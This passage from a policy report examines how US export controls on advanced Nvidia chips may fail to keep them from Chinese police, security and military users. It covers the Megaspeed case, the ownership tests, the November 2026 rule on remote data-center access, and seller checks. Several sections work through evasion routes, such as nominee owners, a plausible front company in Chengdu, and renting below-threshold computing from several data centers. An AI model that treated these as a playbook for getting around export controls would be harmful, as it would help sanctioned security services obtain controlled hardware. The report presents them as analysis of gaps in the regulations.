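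A contract with a listed university does not prove a violation. Some of Nvidia's weaker products fall outside the EAR if the company makes them abroad and they contain little controlled American content, and Chinese companies can legally sell those even to a listed university. A low price can also rule out a controlled chip. In 2024 Shanghai Pusai Electronics, an Nvidia partner with 13 employees, won a 90,000 yuan contract to supply a workstation to a PLA unit. That is about $12,500, less than half the average price of a controlled chip in the university contracts. Pusai later advertised servers compatible with the A100 and H100 on its website, but this workstation probably contained neither chip.

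Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions about how it checks members of its partner network, but said that companies are "always free to join" and that members do not necessarily receive products from it. That reply is weak in the case of SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller, which has published a letter from an Nvidia executive authorizing it to sell data center products in mainland China. The letter forbids sales to restricted users. Just below the letter, SinoInfo lists two state-owned missile and space groups among its own partners, although that could mean as little as one past sale of something other than those products.

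Another partner, Shandong Yiran, said it had signed agreements with Nvidia not to sell to customers on the American ban list. To enforce such an agreement, Nvidia would need to know who the reseller's customers are. In response to the magazine's findings, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies.

Analysts can sometimes find a link between companies that ownership records do not show. WireScreen's data trace the Nvidia partner Xiamen Yuanchou, known as Rithmax, to investment funds of the Xiamen local government. But its registration papers list phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and at least 22 inventors on its patent applications share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. Rithmax also describes four of its servers in the same words as Inspur. The matching phone numbers and names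 are better evidence than the marketing text, which any reseller might copy. But they don't prove that Inspur controls Rithmax, since former Inspur staff might have founded it. Neither company responded to the magazine.

WireScreen (2026) used shared identifiers in the same way to find companies that were linked to Tsinghua University's suppliers but never appeared in a contract. These companies are leads for an investigator. The study does not conclude that any chips arrived or explain how the suppliers got them.

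### Megaspeed

C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than 300 times the value of its 50 shipments. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, puts the number of chips at about 136,000, more than half of them Blackwell. There is a dispute over who really owns Megaspeed and whether all its chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces Megaspeed to 2015, when it was called 7Road International. According to Thairath Online, it was then the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023, Huang's company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. That same month, BIS began requiring licenses for controlled chips going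 to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese parents. A careful exporter would have asked about the timing, though it may be a coincidence.

According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia's spokesperson said that Megaspeed's owners and operations were entirely outside China, that it had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. C4ADS describes "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a registered shareholder can hold shares for somebody else. Senator Cotton's office, citing a press report, wrote in an October 2025 letter that Megaspeed's chief executive lived in Shanghai and that its other executives were also mostly based in China.

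Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden administration official, told The New York Times for its article *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership. A red flag is a circumstance that requires an exporter to inquire further before shipping. The executives' location is a good reason to ask who funded the company and who receives its profits, but it does not establish that the owner is Chinese.

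The main evidence of diversion is a mismatch in quantities. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to use. A separate Tom's Hardware article reported that BIS inspectors found servers still in shipping crates at a Malaysian site in late 2024. Those servers had evidently not yet gone to China, and a fast-growing cloud company may well have servers waiting for space or electricity. The gap between imports and capacity is stronger evidence, but Megaspeed may have used data centers that it did not disclose.

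Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, according to the joint statement, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm who has an item and what it is used for. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by The Next Web, relayed a *New York Times* report that the Commerce inquiry had stalled after the lawyer intervened. A week later the two departments issued their statement, which did not mention the lawyer, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting.

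On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. News reports have blurred this difference. For example, AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

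Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Matching the GPUs' serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records could settle whether any chips are missing, especially if investigators could check the count themselves. Singapore is still investigating the company. AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, has been accused of ties to Beijing, and that Singapore questioned her, then released her because it found no basis for prosecution.

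### Evidence about China and evidence about security services

Even if Megaspeed sent chips to China, this would not show that a security service received them. China's internet and AI companies want chips by the thousand, far more than the PLA has sought in most known requests. Without specific evidence about its user, a smuggled chip is therefore more likely to end up with a commercial company.

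Customs records and procurement records cover opposite ends of the supply chain. The shipments C4ADS found end with a recipient in Hong Kong or mainland China. The military contract awards WireScreen found begin with a Chinese supplier that already has the chips or hopes to find them. In 2023, for instance, a PLA cyber unit bought A100s and A800s along with American network security equipment. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practicing cyberattacks. The record doesn't show how the supplier got the chips. Civilian customers in China could still import A800s without a license for most of that year.

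Ideally, an investigator would connect the two kinds of record by finding the same serial number in both. A weaker link would be a supplier that received a chip model from abroad shortly before winning a military contract for it. None of these studies traces a server all the way from its original seller to a police, MSS or PLA user. Still, strong evidence of smuggling into China and of military demand there makes it reasonable to infer that smuggled servers reach the PLA. The inference is much weaker for the police and the MSS, because there is so little evidence that they sought these chips.

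### The 50 percent ownership rule

BIS has written two ownership tests for buyers that operate through other companies. The affiliates rule covers companies owned by listed organizations, and the headquarters test covers companies with a Chinese parent. Only the headquarters test is now in force.

*Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), published in the Federal Register, explains that BIS needed the affiliates rule because a listed company could set up a new subsidiary, which BIS then had to list as well. The rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate". The Treasury Department has long used a similar ownership test for its sanctions.

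If two listed companies own 30 and 25 percent of a server reseller, the rule adds their stakes together, and the total of 55 percent is enough to cover the reseller, even if the two owners are unrelated. If one owner's entry requires a license for every item and the other's only for some goods, the stricter requirement applies.

BIS applies the rule to indirect ownership one step at a time. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a reseller. The rule covers the holding company because of the 60 percent stake and then treats it as a restricted owner itself. The reseller is covered because the holding company owns half of it, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 30 percent.

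A single listed owner with a 49 percent stake does not trigger the rule. BIS told exporters to treat significant minority stakes and other ties, such as shared board members, as red flags, and it can still list the company by name. If a listed company owns 49 percent of a holding company that has no other listed owners, the rule also does not cover a reseller that the holding company owns outright.

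A listed company could even hold most of the financial interest in a reseller without triggering the rule. For example, it might own 20 percent of the reseller directly and 45 percent of a holding company that owns the other 80 percent. Its share of the reseller's profits would then be 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80, or 56 percent. If BIS followed the Treasury's method, however, only the direct 20 percent would count, because the listed company's stake in the holding company is below the threshold.

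One Nvidia partner, Shenzhen CECport Technologies, is close to the threshold. The Wire China reports that Chinese government entities own 49.1 percent of it and names the state-owned China Electronics Corporation as a major investor. That corporation is on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies, but that list does not count under the affiliates rule, which covers only owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain other Treasury sanctions lists.

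The affiliates rule would not cover a technology company wholly owned by an unlisted state security department, because the owner is not on a list. BIS wrote this limit into the text for unlisted military end-users, a category that includes civilian intelligence organizations. The company would have to meet the definition of a military end-user itself. The rule also does not cover American companies, so it would not restrict Nvidia's sales to Aivres in California even if Inspur owned all of Aivres.

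Checking names against the government's screening list would no longer have been enough. Exporters would have had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS warned that they could be liable even for an honest mistake. If an exporter knew that a listed organization owned part of a customer but could not establish how much, it would have had to resolve the question, get a license or find an exception. BIS acknowledged that this would take more work where ownership information is scarce, as it increasingly is in China.

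The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and Washington suspended it six weeks later, on 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues, explains that the suspension was part of a trade deal, in return for China suspending new controls on rare earths and related goods. A year later BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. At the same time, China extended a suspension of its own controls on 16 American organizations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Whether the rule returns in January may depend more on trade talks than on how well it works.

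In the meantime, a listing again covers a company's branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, which is partly why the Megaspeed listing names seven companies.

### The headquarters test

The headquarters test requires a license for controlled chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the requirement on 17 November 2023. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied.

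BIS had to confirm that the older requirement still applied because the rules had changed. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave exporters reason to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials disagreed about whether it had, and about whether Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia and Singapore had bought Blackwell chips in the meantime. The article describes an 18-month gap, but the dates it gives, May 2025 and May 2026, are about a year apart.

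The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips.

The headquarters test covers some companies that the affiliates rule would not, but it applies only to controlled chips. Under the headquarters test, a Singapore subsidiary of an ordinary Chinese games company needs a license for an H200 even though no listed organization owns any of it. If a listed surveillance company owned 60 percent of that subsidiary, the affiliates rule would also restrict its purchases of weaker chips. At present, such ownership does not restrict those purchases.

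The May guidance gives no ownership percentage and does not define an ultimate parent, which is a problem in cases like Megaspeed. If Tan is the real owner, the company has no Chinese parent. If he holds the shares for a Chinese company, that company may be the ultimate parent, in which case the exporter needed a license all along. Megaspeed's headquarters may also be in Shanghai, if its executives make their decisions there. An exporter that saw only the Singapore company registry would miss both a Chinese parent and a Shanghai headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on remote computing goes further, requiring companies to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and other embargoed countries.

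### Resellers with no ownership tie

Both tests depend on who owns the buyer, so neither catches an independent reseller. Suppose two Malaysian citizens own a trading company in Penang. The company buys four servers with controlled chips and sells them to an integrator in Shenzhen, which installs them for a police bureau that the company's owners may never have heard of. The affiliates rule would not apply because no listed organization owns any part of the trading company, and the headquarters test does not apply because the company has no Chinese parent.

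The sale to Shenzhen is still illegal without a license, because the chips are going to China. But the original exporter would not have spotted the problem through the ownership tests. Its best clues would have been in the trading company's behavior, such as an order far too large for its business or a refusal to say where the servers would go. Since November 2026 the exporter has also generally needed a license to ship controlled chips to Malaysia, so BIS can ask about the trading company before the servers leave. If the servers held only below-threshold chips, the exporter would normally need no license for Malaysia, and whether the later sale to the police needed one would again depend on the disputed meaning of "national police".

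Ownership tests can also encourage evasion through nominees. A Chinese buyer whose ownership of an importer would trigger a test can instead pay an unrelated company to import the servers, or lend it the money to buy them. A shareholder register would not show the loan, though a bank might notice it.

### Listing addresses

Registering a new company is quick and cheap, so when BIS lists a shell company, its owners can start another. In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, mainly because of goods going to Russia. A supplier that deals with a company at a listed address may need a license even if the company itself isn't listed.

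An address can link companies that share nothing else in the records. Each new Chinese company gets its own registration code, so if the people behind one company start another in the same office, the address may be the only detail that stays the same. BIS was particularly concerned about offices where one service company provides the registered address for many clients, and about logistics companies that handle large volumes of diverted goods.

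When an address is listed, an honest company that uses the same address service as a smuggler may find that its suppliers need licenses, while the smuggler can rent another address. Listing is therefore likely to work best where moving is expensive, such as at a warehouse with its own staff and equipment.

BIS also decided not to combine address listings with the affiliates rule. For example, the rule would not cover a company in Kuala Lumpur wholly owned by an unlisted parent at a listed Hong Kong address. BIS reasoned that a company at a different address may not present the same risk. The decision protects ordinary businesses whose parents use a registration service, but a smuggler could keep the Hong Kong company as the owner and have a subsidiary elsewhere receive the servers.

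## Rented computing and shared data centers

Customs and procurement records help investigators trace a server to whoever takes delivery of it, but this method does not work when the user rents computing time. A cloud or telecommunications company buys the servers, keeps them in its own data center and sells time on them to customers, such as a police bureau, that log in remotely. The import records correctly list the company as the recipient, and only its contracts and login records show who uses the chips. Outsiders can rarely see those contracts and login records, although a public body may publish a tender for the service.

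### Why logging in is not an export

Until November 2026, US export controls did not cover most rented computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. An export moves something, such as a chip or a copy of a program, whereas a remote user sends in data and gets results back while the chip stays where it is. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a customer in China the use of a chip that would have required a license to ship to that customer.

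Military intelligence was an exception. Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids Americans without a license to perform services that they know will assist a military-intelligence end-user. An unlicensed American cloud company could not knowingly rent servers to the Intelligence Bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, wherever the servers were. But the ban does not cover services for the police or the MSS, and a Malaysian cloud company with no American staff would not have to obey it.

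### A PLA request and a telecom company in Xinjiang

Most of the chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on the buyer's own premises, but several were for cloud computing. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster and required the supplier to "be able to provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 GPU compute resources".

A core hour is one processor core working for one hour. Ten million core hours is a modest order, equal to about 1,140 cores running for a year, or roughly 18 servers with 64 cores each. McFaul and Bresnick describe the request as an attempt to reach controlled American hardware through an intermediary. That is true of the A100, but the V100 is an older chip with a score of about 2,000, well below the main threshold, and a supplier with only V100s could have met the requirement. The request is good evidence that a PLA unit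 was willing to rent, but not that it ever used a controlled chip. If the winning supplier had A100s that entered China before October 2022, there would be no smuggled shipment for investigators to find.

The clearest public example of a shared provider is China Telecom Xinjiang, a subsidiary of a state-owned telecom group. C4ADS found that the company operates at least four data centers in the region, has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, and serves organizations "designated as military or intelligence agencies". Its suppliers include a defense contractor and a state security contractor.

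There is much better evidence of who the customers are than of whether they use AI chips. A telecom company also sells phone lines, internet connections and storage, so a military customer may never run anything on the chips.

The US Treasury has sanctioned the parent company, China Telecom, but the sanctions restrict Americans from investing in it, not from selling it servers. C4ADS wants BIS to put China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries on the Entity List. While the affiliates rule is suspended, BIS would have to name the subsidiaries separately. A listing would make it harder for the companies to get new American equipment, but they could still rent out the servers they have.

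### Planned data centers in western China

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarizes a 2025 Bloomberg investigation of investment documents, tenders and official filings. Companies planned 39 data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, with more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. About 70 percent of the capacity was to go into a state-owned facility in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Another developer, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 of the servers.

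These are plans, and Bloomberg found no proof that the chips had arrived or would arrive soon. The documents contained no explanation of how the companies would get them. Local officials were offering investors incentives, including a 20 percent discount on electricity, which may have encouraged some developers to promise more than they could build. Construction was under way in Yiwu, where a large solar power tower already stood, but the tower is not evidence of which chips will be used there.

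Xinjiang has at least one finished data center. According to Chinese government statements, its speed is 24,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), which Tom's Hardware reports as equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion is correct if the figure refers to operations on 8-bit numbers. Enough Chinese chips could reach the same total, so the center may not contain any H100s.

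People familiar with US investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply 100,000 restricted chips. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had around 25,000. That now looks far too low, because even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 is more than ten times higher. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a similar finding from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s. So a shortage of smuggled chips is no longer a strong reason to doubt the plans. But the western sites would compete for those chips with internet companies across China, and nobody has shown that the sites got them.

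The published details also do not include the name of any police or intelligence customer. The developers had ordinary reasons to choose the region, including cheap land, sun and wind for electricity, and high ground that helps with cooling. Other cities, such as Chongqing, can use the finished center. Police in Xinjiang could likewise rent computers in another province, so a data center's location is poor evidence of who uses it.

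### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds a control on data centers, section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to customers covered by the headquarters test, such as companies with a Chinese parent. The control applies wherever the data center is located and whether it serves those customers directly or indirectly. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

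"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across chips. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach the limit. (*BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, similarly equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs.) Reaching it takes about 2,400 A100s, but only 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if each scores around 40,000, as they can. The 2,304 Blackwell chips at Indosat in Indonesia would exceed seven times the limit if the Chinese startup there rented them all.

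The threshold measures the chips' combined speed, not the total computing a customer uses. On its face, a customer who rents 800 H200s for one day exceeds it, while a customer who rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting about 320 times as much computing.

Whether a data center exceeds the limit can also depend on whether its Chinese customers count separately or together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing for "an entity" in one sentence of its explanation and for "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 100 H200s would be over the limit only if BIS added them up. The law firm Morrison Foerster assumes that they count together, as a cautious operator would, when it suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

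Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator also cannot avoid the rule by taking on Chinese customers only after the chips arrive, because the EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control applies to such changes even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

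Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

To comply, a data center's operator has to learn where each customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is, and whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls it, directly or indirectly. Since indirect access counts, the operator also has to ask whether the customer resells computing and to whom. Chip exporters have to investigate their own customers in the same way. Neither has to find out whether a Chinese customer works for the police or the MSS, and section 744.24 treats a provincial police department the same as a games company.

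The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A police system that ranks residents by suspicion might use similar mathematics, but it would not be commercial. The exemption is hard to apply in practice because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. An operator relying on it needs to know what its customer is running, and a customer that rents whole servers may not let the operator check.

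### Licenses for five more countries

Exporters now also need a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a license unless it knows it will provide more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies.

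For other companies in the five countries, BIS can use the license application to ask who will rent the chips. It can do this less often in countries such as Japan, where an exporter needs a license under the new control only if it knows about the Chinese customers. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter rules on their own chip purchases.

### Police and telecom customers under the rule

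The Guangxi police had leased servers abroad by 2018. A city public security bureau that wanted to search recordings with a language model could likewise rent a server with eight H200s from a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. The eight chips come to about 126,000 units, or 1 percent of the threshold, so the new control would not require a license. Even if BIS counted all of a data center's Chinese customers together, up to 94 bureaus could each rent such a server there without exceeding the limit.

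Whether city police count as "national police" would usually not matter either, because nobody has exported anything to the bureau. It might matter if the exporter knew from the start that the servers were partly for the police, because the military end-user rule covers items intended "in part" for a military end-user. Otherwise, BIS's best opportunity would be the cloud company's own application to bring H200s into Malaysia. BIS could approve it on the condition that the company not serve police or intelligence customers, but the company would have to recognize such customers.

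Now suppose a Chinese state telecom company rents 1,000 H200s in the same data center and resells the time to customers in China, including a police bureau. The chips total about 15.8 million units and the telecom company is headquartered in China, so the data center needs a license. The operator can determine this without identifying the police bureau, but BIS may still want the customer list before it decides on the application.

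If the telecom company rented only 700 H200s, the total would be about 11 million units and the data center would not need a license under this control. But if the same company bought a single H200 to install in Malaysia, the seller would need a license, because the headquarters test has no minimum quantity. A Chinese company that wants to avoid licensing therefore has good reason to rent moderate amounts of computing from several unconnected data centers, since no single operator would see the total.

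The rule has the least effect on a data center inside China that already holds its chips. For example, a data center might have 3,000 A100s that entered the country lawfully before October 2022. These come to about 15 million units, and the phrase "wherever located" in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explanation is broad enough to include China. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing evasion through data centers "in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI.) The threat of future export restrictions is also weak, because the data center already needs a license to get new controlled chips. BIS can therefore do almost nothing if a police bureau rents some of the A100s.

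BIS has more control over H200s that enter China under license. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users. This condition has no 12-million-unit threshold. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese cloud company could hardly refuse an MSS request for computing time, and it would be unlikely to report the request to the United States.

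The new control also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips that never leave the country are not exports. Rogelberg (2026) reported in December, in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, that Chinese companies can still use Nvidia hardware there. The Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump. According to C4ADS, China Telecom claims that it still operates data centers in the country. But a security service that rented through an American data center would take a larger risk, because US investigators can subpoena the operator.

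### Early assessments

The rule still requires a license only when someone exports or transfers chips or changes how a data center uses them. Renting in small amounts remains outside the requirement. Some accounts make the rule sound broader, such as AIAIAI.FYI, which says it treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Wiley's lawyers more carefully say that the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

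Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely "contestable." An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong defense if BIS now accused it of having broken the law by renting out computing. The firm identifies the threshold and how computing is added up as key subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

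BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Exporters will still have to ask BIS what the unclear parts mean.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) as an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands". That is a fair description of its effect on large Chinese AI companies, which seem to have been its main target. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how such companies legally rented chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The 12-million-unit threshold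 suits a rule aimed at these companies, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but it is not suited to stopping a police bureau or PLA laboratory that needs eight or sixteen.

The rule could still affect the security services indirectly, because PLA units use models from Chinese AI companies. If the rule slows those companies down, the PLA may eventually have weaker models. How much it will slow them is uncertain. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese companies may train their models at home and use foreign data centers mainly to run them. That would increase demand for chips inside China, where the rule has the least effect.

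### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to an item much as it controls the item's export. BIS could then require a license even when nothing is shipped or transferred, for instance before a cloud company rented a single controlled chip to a Chinese police bureau. The company would still have to know who the customer was, and a bureau could sign up through a reseller or a front company.

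The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. In April, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that Congress had not yet passed any of the dozens of measures proposed to restrict China's access to American chips and related technology. In its November rule, BIS tied its control to the movement and use of hardware and did not restrict small rentals, which suggests that the act was still not law by then. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

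## Checks by sellers and inspectors

When a security service tries to buy a controlled chip rather than rent one, the seller should examine the customer before shipping. US officials can also visit the customer before deciding on a license or after the hardware arrives. Sellers have to do most of the checking, because BIS has few inspectors and they can't enter a building in China without the Chinese government's agreement.

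### What a seller has to know

Several end-user rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of who the customer is or what it will do with the goods. A seller with no reason to suspect that its customer is an unlisted MSS institute can therefore send it a below-threshold graphics card without breaking the military end-user rule.

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. The same standard applies to banks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a bank can break the rules by financing a transaction despite red flags, and BIS advises banks to give heavy weight to a customer's presence on one of its lists.

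No regulation sets a numerical threshold for "high probability". In the hypothetical example of 10,000 technology firms, a single screening test was right about only 15 percent of the firms it flagged. Such a flag would hardly make a seller aware of a high probability, but it would give the seller a reason to ask questions.

The official instructions for sellers are in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The seller first checks the transaction for red flags, such as a customer who won't discuss the end use, a product that doesn't fit the customer's business, an offer of cash for an expensive item, or a freight company named as the final destination. If there is a red flag, the seller has to inquire and then review all the information again. If the answers don't resolve it, the seller should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

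A seller generally has no duty to verify what a customer tells it unless there is a red flag. But it may not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it, as when a manager tells sales staff to discourage customers from talking about the end use. Failing to read Chinese procurement notices probably doesn't break this rule, although those notices may be the only public sign that a customer works for the police.

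BIS has added red flags for AI chips to its guidance on diversion, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. One red flag is a data center that can't show it has the electricity and cooling to run what it has ordered. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 250 eight-chip servers need 2.8 megawatts, far more than a small server room can supply. Two servers need only about 22 kilowatts, which many office buildings can supply. The test is therefore good at catching a reseller with an implausibly large order but of little use against a PLA laboratory that wants sixteen chips.

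Ownership by a listed company can also be a red flag. While the affiliates rule is suspended, a company's listing generally doesn't cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries, but JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* notes that BIS still expects exporters to assess red flags when dealing with them. The seller has to be satisfied that the subsidiary isn't buying for its parent.

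A seller's responsibility usually weakens once someone else resells the goods. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what distributors and resellers do with the chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them.

### A customer check and a competent front

Suppose a provincial state security department set up a company in Chengdu in 2020. The company does real work analyzing medical scans for a few hospitals, and it now wants to buy two servers with H200s. The department plans to use them at night to search intercepted recordings. Running such a company would take no unusual skill.

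The seller first checks the buyer's identity by collecting its legal name, registration number, address and date of incorporation, which it may compare with the Chinese business registry. The security service's front company passes easily because it is a real company with an office and a tax record. It was incorporated before the chip controls of October 2022, but a service that hadn't planned so far ahead could have bought an older firm.

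The seller next checks who owns the customer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises that sellers of controlled chips must establish before shipment where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Holland & Knight (2026) similarly recommend thorough research into corporate structure. The Chengdu company is openly Chinese, so these checks only confirm that the sale needs a license. Its registered shareholders are two private citizens, who hold the shares for the department under an agreement that does not appear in any registry.

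The seller then compares the declared use with the customer's line of business. Image analysis needs GPUs, and two servers is a sensible number for a firm of that size. The hospitals would confirm that they are the firm's customers.

Screening against government lists is the easiest step to automate. The seller checks the names of the company, its owners and its executives against the Entity List, the Military End-User List, the Unverified List, the Denied Persons List (people and companies that BIS has barred from exporting) and the Treasury's sanctions lists. This screening can miss a company that officials have never heard of.

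Finally, the seller looks for red flags and finds none. The customer pays by bank transfer, accepts installation and maintenance, and employs engineers who can answer technical questions, so the seller can sincerely confirm that it is a civilian firm.

Better research might expose the front company by showing, for example, that one of its directors won a prize from the MSS, or that its phone number also belongs to a company that has sold equipment to the state security department. Thorne found clues like these about BIETA by going through the careers of more than twenty people. A seller with hundreds of customers is unlikely to do that much research for a sale of two servers.

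Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks, in which exporters would use commercial platforms such as WireScreen to search for hidden links to listed bodies. They concede that a platform with incomplete data may miss a sophisticated buyer, and Chinese company data are getting harder to obtain. Another weakness is that, to spare exporters, they would require the stricter check only in high-risk cases, which they suggest defining by the existing red flags. The Chengdu company raises no red flag, so exporters would not run the stricter check on it.

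Ordinary checks stop careless buyers. A firm that switched from food trading to GPU distribution in one day, like some of the military suppliers WireScreen found, would struggle to explain its order to an attentive seller. The security service behind it would have to spend money and time on a better cover, or buy from a seller who doesn't check.

### Visits by US officials

BIS carries out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, officials visit a proposed customer to see whether it exists and could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they visit the location listed in the license or shipping documents to see whether the goods are there.

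BIS does somewhat more than a thousand checks a year worldwide. It relies mainly on export control officers at American embassies and consulates, who have numbered only about a dozen in recent years. One or two of them have covered mainland China, where BIS has typically done dozens of checks a year. At fifty visits a year, BIS would need 56 years to visit one public security bureau in each of China's 2,800 county-level divisions.

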